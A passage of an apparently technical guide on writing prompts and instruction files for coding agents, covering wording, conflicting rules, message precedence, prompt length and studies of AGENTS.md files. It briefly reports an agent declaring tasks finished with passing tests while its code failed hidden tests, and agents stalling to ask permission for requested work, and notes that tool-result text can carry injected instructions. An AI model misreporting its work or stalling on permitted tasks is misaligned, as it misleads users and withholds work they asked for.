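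Conditional wording did worse than both direct forms on the three models where wording had a significant effect. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that the rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first judge whether its action meets the condition. Agents changed a Python function in more than 90% of sessions, so the condition added a step but excluded few sessions. A rule that applies only occasionally still needs its condition.

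The experiment tested each wording with one sentence and used only one, rather odd rule, so part of each gap may come from the particular sentence. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the two open-weight models ran in a different harness, qwen-code, so the open-weight models' very low scores could come from the model, the harness or the combination.

### Positive phrasing and examples

Anthropic also advises telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. For example, it suggests asking for smoothly flowing prose paragraphs instead of writing "Do not use markdown in your response". A ban rules out one option but doesn't specify what to do instead. In web design, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tends to switch to a different fixed palette when told not to use cream, but follows a concrete colour specification precisely.

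Evidence that negative wording itself is the problem is mixed. The prohibition in the AGENTS.md experiment was a double negative ("never… without"), so it is a poor test of a plain "do not". *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compares six forms of instructions that ask for an exact count. One form with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 points relative to the positive form, but another had compliance close to that of the positive form. Lengthening the positive instruction lowered compliance by 6.7 points, and moving its target later lowered it by 18.2. Some of the apparent harm from negative phrasing may therefore come from long sentences that put the requirement near the end.

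Anthropic's advice on examples depends on their purpose. In its general guide, Anthropic describes them as one of the most reliable ways to steer output format, tone and structure. It recommends examples that resemble the real use, vary enough to prevent the model from copying an accidental pattern, and sit inside tags that separate them from the instructions. But in its July 2026 post on context engineering, Anthropic reports that examples of tool use confine its newest models to a narrow range of approaches, and it now prefers to put the information into the tool's design. For instance, a model can infer how to use a to-do tool from a status field that accepts only "pending", "in_progress" and "completed". Examples are therefore more suitable when the output should resemble them, as with a changelog entry, than when the agent should find its own method.

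### Emphasis, threats and politeness

Developers wrote many emphatic instructions, such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", because earlier models often failed to use a tool when they should have. The same wording can make a newer model overuse a tool it already uses appropriately. Anthropic reports this risk for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which respond more strongly to the system prompt than their predecessors, and recommends the plain "Use this tool when..." instead.

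OpenAI's August 2025 guide to GPT-5 describes a prompt from Cursor, an AI code editor, that told the model to "Be THOROUGH when gathering information" and to get the "FULL picture" before replying. This had worked with older models, but GPT-5 gathered context readily without such urging, and on small tasks it searched repeatedly for things it already knew. Cursor softened the language and removed the "maximize_" prefix from the section's tag. OpenAI says the unnecessary tool calls then stopped, but gives no counts.

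For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends keeping ALWAYS, NEVER and "must" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields. For judgment calls, such as when to search or ask a question, it recommends decision rules. For example, "Search when a required fact is missing" avoids the unnecessary searches that "ALWAYS search before answering" causes when the agent already has the answer.

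In controlled tests, the effect of an instruction's verb varied by model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compares eight verbs of obligation, grouped by strength as "must", "should" and "recommend". gpt-oss, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 complied almost every time with all of them. Compliance by Grok and DeepSeek collapsed when the wording was weaker than an imperative, so "must" is a sensible choice for a real requirement. Context had a more uniform effect than the verb. Authorisation from a manager or a board policy on costs sharply reduced compliance across the models.

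Pressuring a model in the prompt appears to do more harm than good. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (2026), prompts that pressured the model produced less correct code than neutral prompts, and more security warnings from Bandit, which scans Python code. The effects were clearest on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Pressure and rational persuasion were both associated with higher rates of hallucination.

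Research on politeness in prompts has produced contradictory results. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o answered 84.8% of very rude prompts correctly and 80.8% of very polite ones, a gap equivalent to two of the test's 50 base questions. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) found instead that polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11%, but not consistently across languages or models. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), even extreme emotional wording changed accuracy on medical questions only modestly, and in no consistent direction.

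None of these experiments tests the effect of capital letters or words such as "CRITICAL" on their own in a coding agent's prompt. The case against using them is based on the developers' reports, which at least agree with one another. There is no good reason to tune a prompt's politeness.

### How two rules collide

OpenAI's GPT-5 guide contains a prompt for a fictional medical scheduling assistant with two conflicting rules that are easy to miss. One rule forbids the assistant from scheduling an appointment without explicit patient consent recorded in the chart. A later rule tells it to give urgent patients the earliest same-day slot without contacting them.

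1. A patient asks for a routine appointment. Only the consent rule applies, and the assistant follows it. Tests with routine cases reveal nothing wrong.
2. An urgent patient arrives with no consent on record. Both rules apply, and booking the slot satisfies only one of them.
3. The model looks for an interpretation that satisfies both. OpenAI says that GPT-5 spends reasoning tokens on this search instead of picking a rule at random, so contradictions can harm it more than other models.
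4. The model acts on some interpretation. The prompt does not determine which, so another run may end differently.

The prompt also required the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, yet told it to direct emergencies to 911 immediately. OpenAI resolved this conflict by adding that the assistant should skip the lookup in an emergency. This fix works because it specifies which rule to set aside and when. OpenAI's fix for the booking rule is weaker because it lets the assistant book a slot after informing the patient, which is not the same as obtaining recorded consent.

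Conflicting instructions cause different problems in later models. OpenAI warns that raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort can worsen results when instructions conflict, because the model may overthink or search unnecessarily. GPT-6 Astra may stop work early when a skill file contains unclear or conflicting guidance. Contradictions do not always do measurable harm, however. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an experiment by McMillan in which conflicting policies did not change compliance.

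A model that pauses over conflicting instructions at least alerts the user, but models more often resolve the conflict without mentioning it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models pairs of incompatible instructions. Among replies that followed one of the two, at most 2.92% flagged the conflict or hedged, as measured by keyword patterns.

Conflicts between skills can be especially hard to see because the agent still completes the task when it drops a rule, such as a ban on touching git. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) describes a model with two skills for the same job. The model followed all six rules of one skill, but the only rule it followed from the other was the one they shared. It dropped the rest, even those that conflicted with nothing. Loading the skills in the opposite order did not help, but merging them into one file did.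 *One Skill Too Many* (2026), which draws on 20,947 repositories, finds that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job.

Sometimes the best way to fix conflicting instructions is to replace a rigid rule with one that fits more situations. Claude Code's old system prompt included instructions to write no comments by default and to limit any comment to one short line, which conflicted with users' requests for documentation. The new version has an instruction to write code like the surrounding code and "match its comment density, naming, and idiom", which is less likely to conflict with those requests.

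### Four agents and one clash

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found a clash of this kind by accident. He gave four coding agents three-step tasks in small web applications, with and without a 278-word rules file, and checked the results with tests that the agents could not see.

One line in the file required any handler that a client can retry, such as one for webhooks or payment calls, to be idempotent, meaning that a repeated request has no additional effect. The handler had to require an idempotency key, a unique label that the caller sends so that the server can recognise repeats. Another line required agents to implement exactly what each task specified, and the tasks did not specify such keys. When requirements were ambiguous, agents had to choose the strictest reading consistent with the task without adding to its scope.

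Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, applied the idempotency rule to routes for which the tasks had not mentioned it. The tests it wrote for its own version passed. The hidden tests followed the task descriptions and never sent an idempotency key, so requests to those routes failed. Because each step built on the previous one, an early misreading also spoiled the later steps.

Codex CLI's score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the rules file to 67.7% with it. The scores of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model each changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex CLI scored 100% with a neutral file of about the same length, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI said it had finished and its tests passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

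Codex CLI's interpretation is defensible given the file's instruction to prefer strict readings, and another evaluator could have written hidden tests that required the keys. The result therefore does not show that Codex CLI follows instructions badly. A more precise rule might have avoided the problem, such as "Require an idempotency key only on payment and webhook routes, and only if the task's interface includes one." Dhuri did not test a corrected version.

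The evidence is also thin. Dhuri alone built the repositories, adapted the rules file, wrote the tests and scored the results. Each agent ran once on each repository with each file. Codex CLI's score fell on 6 of 12 repositories, and the 95% interval for its loss runs from 11 to 53 points. All 11 mistaken reports came from just four repositories. The experiment shows that one file can have very different effects on different agents, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens.

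### Precedence between sources

A prompt's author cannot foresee every clash between instructions, but a statement of precedence gives the model a way to settle the unforeseen ones. The usual ranking, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, places system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. Its main purpose is security. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) explains that a model that ignores the ranking may let a user override the developer's constraints, or let malicious text in a tool result take over the task.

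The ranking can lead a coding agent to follow an outdated instruction file over the current code. Suppose AGENTS.md states that the functions in dates.py return text, but someone has since changed them to return date objects. The agent receives the outdated description as an instruction and the current code as tool output, which ranks lower. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should be expected to follow the stale file even after noticing the discrepancy. It proposes adding a sentence giving existing code precedence to the user's own instruction file. The agent can then follow the code on the user's instruction, without having to rank tool output above an instruction.

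There are too few message roles to rank everything an agent reads. Huang and colleagues distinguish six sources of rules for a coding agent. In Codex, two of them, project files and the user's requests, share the user role, so the prompt writer has to specify which takes precedence.

OpenAI suggests telling GPT-6 Astra that the user's explicit instructions take precedence over a skill's guidelines. It also suggests asking the model to name the skill file, quote the relevant instruction and separate explicit requirements from its own interpretation whenever a skill makes it pause or depart from the user's intent. The user can then correct the file instead of guessing which of several texts caused the behaviour.

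### How reliably models respect precedence

Laddha and colleagues tested which of two conflicting instructions a model follows when the text stays the same and only its delivery changes. Their 1,080 scenarios involve choices such as which tool to call first or where to write a file. The table shows how often models followed the earlier instruction, as a percentage of replies that followed either. The ranges cover the models in each family, with thinking off and on where that setting is available.

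| Placement of the earlier line | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the later line | 72–90 | 80–95 | 75–76 |
| In a separate message from the later line | 25–48 | 23–63 | 53 |
| In the system or developer message, with the later line in another message | 6–17 | 12–42 | 63–76 |

When two instructions in the same message conflicted, models usually followed the earlier one, so an exception placed far below its rule in the same file may have little effect. Writing the exception into the rule itself is safer. Order had a different effect across messages, and the Qwen models mostly ignored the official ranking of messages. The gpt-oss models followed it more often, as OpenAI had trained them to.

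In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy over a conflicting instruction less often when the policy was at the start of the system message than when the same text was in a labelled user message. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points. The cause is uncertain because these models' chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its distance from those definitions.

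Sending a policy after the competing instruction instead of before it raised the policy's success rate by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3 and by 12 to 20 points on gpt-oss. Repeating a policy later may therefore help, but the same tendency to follow more recent text also helps an attacker whose instructions arrive in a tool result.

These experiments used short, artificial instructions and included no hosted models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They show which factors to test, but their percentages do not apply to Claude Code or Codex.

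Evidence suggests that coding agents often follow the immediate request over a standing rule. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an evaluation by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects' rules on AI contributions. When the rules called for rejecting the contribution, none of the four models complied, even with the exact rule in the prompt. Three of Dhuri's four agents also followed the task rather than the file. A team that wants a project rule to hold against a contrary request should state explicitly that the rule takes precedence and test it with such a request.

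Explicit priority numbers help models choose between conflicting instructions, but they don't guarantee that a model will follow the higher-priority one. When Laddha and colleagues labelled each instruction with a priority, turning on thinking raised how often Qwen3.5-122B followed the higher-priority instruction from 76% to 95%. These figures leave out replies that followed neither instruction. When those replies are counted as failures, no model kept even two priority levels in order 95% of the time.

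Conflicting instructions are harder to resolve when there are more levels of priority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 853 tasks, half of them coding tasks, with up to 12 levels. The frontier models of April 2026 were only about 40% accurate. One or two plain statements of precedence are therefore safer than an elaborate ranking, and a rule that must never be overridden belongs in the harness's permissions.

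## Prompt length and moving prompts between models

Shortening a prompt is one way to reduce conflicts between its instructions. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began telling developers to cut prompts written for older models, and both reported good results from internal tests. Neither published the tasks or the full prompts. Both companies still recommend long additions when a model shows a particular fault, so a shorter prompt isn't always better.

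### From steps to outcomes

Guides from 2025 often prescribed a method. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered a block of instructions that told the model to start gathering context with broad searches, run narrower ones in parallel, and stop when about 70% of the top results pointed to the same area. A stricter version allowed at most two tool calls. For web apps, another block told the model to write a rubric with five to seven categories, judge its work against it, and start again if the work fell short.

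OpenAI's April 2026 guide to GPT-5.5 recommends describing the desired result and letting the model choose how to reach it. A sample prompt for a customer-service agent gives the goal of resolving the issue end to end and lists criteria for success, such as completing any allowed action before replying. OpenAI contrasts this with step-by-step instructions to inspect A, then B, then compare every field, which it recommends only when the exact path matters. It also tells developers to begin with the smallest prompt that meets the product's requirements. Willison (2026), in *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, remarks that OpenAI recommends starting from scratch instead of trusting old prompts to keep working.

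For the leap-year bug, a step-by-step prompt might tell the agent to open dates.py, list three possible causes, edit the function and run the whole test suite. An outcome-based prompt might read: "Make test_leap_year pass without changing any test or any function's arguments." If the fault is in a different file, the outcome-based prompt still applies.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic describes three stages of prompt length in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, prompts then grew as models became better at understanding them, and now they are shrinking again.

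### Why an old instruction can do harm

The most obvious drawback of a redundant instruction is that it uses tokens. A harness sends the system prompt with every call, so over a job with 40 calls, a 10,000-token prompt adds 400,000 input tokens, while a 2,000-token prompt adds 80,000. Caching makes most of these tokens cheaper, but they still take up space in the context window.

An instruction can also correct a fault that the new model no longer has. Earlier Claude models sometimes needed an instruction twice and could be more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context, so Claude Code gave some guidance on tools in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Anthropic found it could delete the repeats. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also advises deleting instructions to verify work, because the model already does this well and the reminder makes it check too much.

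Detailed guidance can also limit the approaches a model considers. According to OpenAI, old process instructions can narrow GPT-5.5's search or make its answers mechanical. Anthropic says that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its output. Willison records a similar view of lists of prohibitions in his notes on the Claude Code team's practices.

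Better instruction following may be part of the reason. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares the chat prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The older prompt recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one reads "Use as many tool calls as needed to answer well, and no more." Breunig suspects that the model took the numbers too literally, and that old skills misfire on new models for the same reason. This is a guess based on two prompts, and Breunig also allows that Anthropic may have trained the newer model specifically for this task.

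In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the rule on financial details. The older prompt classed them as sensitive and gave a short list of examples. The newer one lets Claude store rent payments, bills and savings goals, but not salaries or account balances. Even a model capable of judging how many searches a question needs cannot infer which private details a company has decided to let it store.

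### OpenAI's lean-prompt result

The most favourable figures for short prompts come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, which *Outcome-First Prompting* (2026) dates to July 9, 2026. In a sample of internal coding-agent runs, leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%.

OpenAI does not specify how much text it removed, how many tasks it ran or how often it repeated them. It is also unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. An agent that scored 60 before the change would score 66 to 69 if the gain is relative and 70 to 75 if it is in percentage points. The result also depends on the original prompts, since cutting text could help a very repetitive prompt a great deal but might not help a concise one at all.

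OpenAI's ranges for the reductions in tokens and cost are similar, which hints that the agents also wrote less or made fewer calls. Cached input is cheap, so deleting only cached prompt text would reduce cost by a smaller percentage than tokens.

OpenAI calls the figures directional and tells developers to test changes on their own tasks. *Outcome-First Prompting* goes much further and claims that an AGENTS.md file in the older style is degrading readers' results in Codex. OpenAI's experiment does not support this, because it tested system prompts, not project instruction files.

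### Claude Code's shorter system prompt

Anthropic reports a more modest result: scores stayed about the same after it removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. The result also applies only to some models. According to This Week in Claude's *Opus 4.8, dynamic workflows, and a $65B Series H*, the shorter prompt became the default in version 2.1.154, released on May 28, 2026. Haiku models, Sonnet models, and Opus 4.7 and earlier kept the longer one.

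Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured the prompts Claude Code was sending. The Opus prompt had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with memory on (a 69% cut) or 514 with memory off (81%). Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including rules against needless abstractions, error handling and comments. A team that uses the short Opus prompt with a smaller model is therefore going against Anthropic's practice at the time.

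Anthropic moved some of the missing text instead of deleting it. Instructions for code review and verification are now in skills, and guidance on tools is in the tool descriptions. The agent also has to search for the full definitions of some tools before using them. It reads the verification instructions only when it loads that skill, so it doesn't read them during simpler tasks.

The system prompt is also a small part of what the model reads. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 169 lines of system prompt and 851 lines of tool text in September 2025. Removing 80% of that system prompt would have cut the combined text by about 13%. The proportions may have changed by mid-2026.

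Claude Code's rule on code comments shows what kind of rewriting was involved. The table gives the old and new rules in full.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruction | "In code: default to writing no comments." | "Write code that reads like the surrounding code:" |
| Detail | "Never write multi-paragraph docstrings or multi-line comment blocks — one short line max." | "match its comment density, naming, and idiom." |

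The old rule sets the same limit for every repository. Suppose each function in dates.py has a five-line docstring describing its arguments. Under the old rule, the agent adds a function with no docstring or a short one-line docstring, and a reviewer has to ask for the rest. Under the new rule, the agent should write a docstring like the others. In a repository without comments, both rules lead to the same code.

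Anthropic knew that the old rule was sometimes wrong, for instance for very complex code, but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. It now trusts newer models to decide for themselves.

The new rule also has weaknesses. Checking whether comments match the surrounding code takes judgment, whereas a script can check whether a comment is longer than one line. The rule gives no guidance in an empty repository, and it may lead the agent to copy bad habits from existing code. Anthropic did not publish a separate test of this change, so its effect on comments is unknown.

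### Cursor's move to GPT-5

Cursor had a similar problem in 2025, when its instruction to gather context thoroughly made GPT-5 search too much. The team softened the instruction rather than simply shortening the prompt. According to OpenAI, the revised section still told the model to gather more information if it was not confident an edit had fully met the request.

Cursor also found faults that required additions to the prompt. GPT-5 wrote long status messages, but its code was terse and full of single-letter variable names. Cursor set the API's verbosity parameter to low to shorten the messages, and added an instruction to write clear code with readable names.

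GPT-5 also sometimes stopped to ask the user before acting. Cursor added a paragraph explaining that the user would see each edit as a proposal and could reject it, so the model could make changes without asking first. The model could not have inferred this from the code, because it depends on Cursor's interface. OpenAI reports that the paragraph improved performance on longer tasks, but gives no figures for any of these changes.

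### When more text helps

Recent guides still recommend a lot of extra text. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests two prompt additions for agents that stop before finishing or ask permission for work the user has already requested. Together they are about 500 words, roughly the length of the whole lean prompt that Product Compass captured with memory off. Anthropic recommends using both but says the first alone keeps most of the effect.

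Another addition tells Claude Fable 5.1 to report unrelated bugs instead of fixing them, and to limit the tests it commits. Anthropic says this substantially reduced unrequested changes and test code, with no measurable change in task success. A team that measured only task success would have seen no benefit from the instruction and might have deleted it.

OpenAI offers eleven sample prompts to correct faults in GPT-6 Astra, such as asking too many questions or running more tests than a small change needs. It says the model follows longer instructions better than earlier models did, but can also be more sensitive to information in its context, so a stray instruction may do more damage.

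A longer prompt beat a shorter one in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement Using the New Optimizer* (2025), which includes both prompts. The task was to write a Python script that finds the most frequent words in a text. The original prompt had about 115 words and several conflicting instructions, such as asking for exact results while allowing approximate methods. The revised prompt was several times longer, with precise requirements and a worked solution. GPT-5 wrote 30 scripts with each prompt.

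| Average result | Short, vague prompt | Long, precise prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | 100% | 100% |
| Running time | 7.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Peak memory | 3,626 KB | 578 KB |
| Adherence, scored by GPT-5 (1–5) | 4.40 | 4.90 |
| Code quality, scored by GPT-5 (1–5) | 4.73 | 4.90 |

The short prompt already produced correct scripts every time. The large drop in memory use is unsurprising because the long prompt specified a memory-saving algorithm and included code for it. The revision removed contradictions and added detail at the same time, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. It also involved single responses, without an agent loop. It does show that extra text can help when it states a requirement the model would not otherwise meet.

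### A short edit that lowered quality

In April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes what followed.

Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. After users complained about quality, it ran ablations on individual lines of the prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

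Anthropic does not name the evaluation or say how many runs it used. It attributes the harm to the limit combined with other prompt changes. The users' complaints are weak evidence about the limit, because many had other causes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in March, and a separate bug had deleted the model's earlier thinking from some sessions. Anthropic says that wordiness makes Opus 4.7 smarter on hard problems, so the limit may have cut text that the model was using to work through them.

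This case supports removing unnecessary instructions, since deleting one improved the result. It is also a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's later report of "no measurable loss", because the length limit had passed Anthropic's tests too. After the April problems, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

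How much a prompt needs to change depends on how different the two models are. OpenAI tells developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and start from a fresh baseline. Anthropic expects prompts for Claude Fable 5 to work well on Claude Fable 5.1 without changes.

Even a small change of model can make an old corrective instruction cause problems. Some earlier models gave frequent updates as they worked, so developers told them to hold all findings for the final response. Claude Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates by default, so the same instruction can leave users without an update for minutes at a time. Anthropic advises removing such instructions before adding a request for more updates.

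It is best to run the old prompt on the new model before editing anything, so that the effects of the model aren't confused with the effects of the edits. The next step is to test reasoning effort. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI recommends starting with the current setting and then trying one level lower. Anthropic recommends retesting every level on Claude Fable 5.1, because the same level name can mean a different amount of thinking on another model.

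Both companies offer tools for the rewriting. OpenAI has a skill that updates a project for a new model, and Claude Code has a command, /doctor, that trims skills and project instruction files. Developers can also ask the model to review its instructions. Product Compass had Claude Fable 5 read 166 instruction files and report contradictions, outdated facts and rules meant for weaker models. It found a fixed date that gave every session the wrong day, and a rule whose explanation used the pattern it banned.

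The author can correct errors like these immediately. When a model flags a rule as no longer needed, that is only a prediction, and the team should test it. Product Compass reports better output after deleting the flagged guardrails, but gives no measurements.

### Removing instructions one group at a time

GPT-5.5's guide recommends building up from a minimal prompt, which suits a new product or a major change of model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes the opposite route, which is safer for a prompt that already works and contains requirements that nobody has written down elsewhere. With a few additions to make the results easier to interpret, the procedure is:

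1. Start with a prompt and a set of tools that work. Run the tests several times and record task success, adherence, tokens and cost.
2. Sort the instructions into groups by purpose, such as searching, comments and testing. Merge exact repeats, so that each instruction appears once.
3. Remove one group of instructions, examples or tools, and change nothing else.
4. Rerun the same tests. If an important score falls by more than the usual variation between runs, restore the group. Otherwise, leave it out.
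5. Repeat with the next group. At the end, compare the final prompt with the original on a broader set of tasks.

The final comparison matters because small losses add up. If each of ten removals lowers the score by one point, and the evaluation can't detect a one-point loss, the team may accept all ten and lose ten points. A loss may also appear only after two groups of instructions are both removed. If one group tells the agent to run the tests and another tells it to report test results, removing either may change nothing, but if both are removed, the agent skips the tests.

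OpenAI advises keeping hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria, as well as examples and style guidance that express a product requirement or correct a measured fault. Product Compass suggests asking whether a strong new employee would need the instruction on their first day. They would need a rule against publishing without approval, but not an order to reread the style guide before every paragraph.

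The procedure works poorly for rules about rare events. If none of the test tasks gives the agent a reason to delete a database, removing the rule against doing so will not change any score. A team should keep such a rule unless it has tested the situation directly, for example in a disposable copy of the system.

Teams that use several models also need to track which instructions belong to which model. After its April problems, Anthropic added guidance to its CLAUDE.md so that a prompt change meant for one model reaches only that model. Briefly noting the model, the date and the fault behind each instruction would also help a team decide what to test first when the next model arrives.

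## Project instruction files and skills

A team that uses Codex or Claude Code does not write the system prompt, but it controls the instruction files in its repository. These are usually named AGENTS.md, a format many agents share, or CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code reads. In experiments, these files reliably change how an agent works, including which tools it runs, but they have little or no detectable effect on whether it solves the task.

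### When each file loads

Suppose the repository in the leap-year example has one CLAUDE.md at its root and another in the calendar folder, which contains dates.py. The repository also has a skill for publishing releases. A user starts Claude Code at the root and asks it to fix the failing test.

1. Before the first call to the model, the harness loads the root file, the user's personal file and any file that the user's organisation has installed on the machine.
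2. The agent opens dates.py, and the harness adds the instruction file from the calendar folder.
3. The release skill stays unloaded. It would load if the user invoked it or the model judged it relevant.

The table compares this with Codex, using the documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

| When text loads | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Organisation and user files; project files from the working directory and every directory above it; rule files without a file pattern | A global file; at most one file per directory from the project root down to the working directory |
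| When the agent opens a file | The instruction file of that subdirectory; rule files whose pattern matches | Nothing further: the search stops at the working directory |
| When a task calls for it | Skills | Skills |

The starting directory therefore matters more in Codex. If the user starts it at the root, the search does not reach the calendar folder's AGENTS.md. Codex also stops adding files once their combined size reaches a limit, which is 32 KiB by default. It works from the root downwards, so it leaves out the most specific files.

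Claude Code lets users split a long instruction file into several through imports, which are lines that name another file to include. Imports help with organisation but save no context, because the imported text loads with the file that imports it. Rule files with a file pattern, such as `src/api/**/*.ts`, do save context because they load only when the agent works on a matching file.

Other harnesses also load nested files late. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe and OpenCode add a nested AGENTS.md when the agent reads a file under the same directory. Gemini CLI and Hermes insert such files into tool results. Since tool output ranks below user messages, rules placed there may carry less weight, though Barbaste and colleagues did not test this.

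Claude Code has been able to read AGENTS.md since September 2026. By default, it reads the file only if there is no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. A personal CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so a developer who adds one for private notes stops Claude Code from loading the team's AGENTS.md. A setting makes it read both.

The companies differ on what happens when two files conflict. OpenAI says that files closer to the working directory override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* likewise gave project rules priority over a user's personal rules. By November, Anthropic had revised the page to say that neither overrides the other and that Claude may follow either.

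### What the files contain

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file at the root, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Where a repository had both, one usually just pointed to the other, so Zarzycki counted them as a single set of instructions. The median set had 818 words, and a tenth of the sets had more than 3,010.

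On average, about 53% of the statements in a set were rules, 30% were descriptions of the project and 18% were references, such as commands and pointers to documents. Rules on code conventions appeared in 74% of repositories, rules on building and delivery in 73%, and rules on the agent's workflow and conduct in 67%. About half included an instruction to verify work before declaring it done. Most rules were plain imperatives, and 74% of rules came without a reason.

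Language models sorted the statements into these categories. Zarzycki agreed with them on only 43–50% of subject areas in a sample of 60 statements, so the figures for subjects are approximate.

Nearly 16% of the sets contained traces of a setup command such as Claude Code's /init, which has the agent study the repository and write a first draft of the instruction file. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study that found sections describing the code's architecture in 72.6% of 328 Claude Code files.

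### Effects on task success

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve tasks. The repositories in SWE-bench have no such files, so the researchers built 138 new tasks from pull requests in 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Language models wrote the task descriptions and tests, and the researchers checked all of them and loosened the tests for 25 tasks. They also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

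Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task once with no instruction file and once with a file that the agent's setup command generated. They also attempted each new task with the developers' own file. The table shows the results for the new tasks.

| Agent and model | Solved, no file (%) | Solved, generated file (%) | Solved, developers' file (%) | Cost per task, no file | Cost, generated file | Cost, developers' file |
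|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 | | | |

Compared with no file, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average, and the generated files lowered it by about 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.37). The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones, by about 4 points, or 7% in relative terms (*p* = 0.038). On SWE-bench Lite, generated files lowered success by half a point. With one run per task, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points.

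The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. GPT-5.2 accounts for much of the average increase on the new tasks, as its cost rose by 42–50%, compared with roughly 6–16% for the other models.

Costs rose because the agents did more work, much of it to follow the files' instructions. With an instruction file present, they ran more tests, searched more and read more files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The developers' files also increased GPT-5.2's reasoning tokens by 20%. The agents were therefore not ignoring the files, so that cannot explain why success did not improve.

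Repository overviews in instruction files did not help agents find the right code. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed, and instruction files did not meaningfully reduce this number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with an instruction file, partly because it searched for the file and reread it even though the text was already in its prompt.

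This is probably because the overviews repeated what agents could find elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the repositories' other documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that a generated file can be useful in a repository with little documentation. The test left out Claude Code to save money.

In another test, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the testing instructions cut the cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. Files written by stronger models were not consistently better, and neither a file's length nor the prompt used to generate it made a clear difference.

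All the tasks were in Python, which models handle well, so a file may help more with an unusual language or toolchain. The success scores also don't measure whether the model followed the file's other requirements, such as adding a changelog entry.

### Does the shape of the file matter?

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured adherence directly in 1,650 Claude Code sessions. The instruction file required the comment `// @tracked` as the first line of every function that the agent added or changed, and a script checked 16,050 functions. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance came from the file. Tsuchida and colleagues later used a Python version of the same marker to compare wordings.

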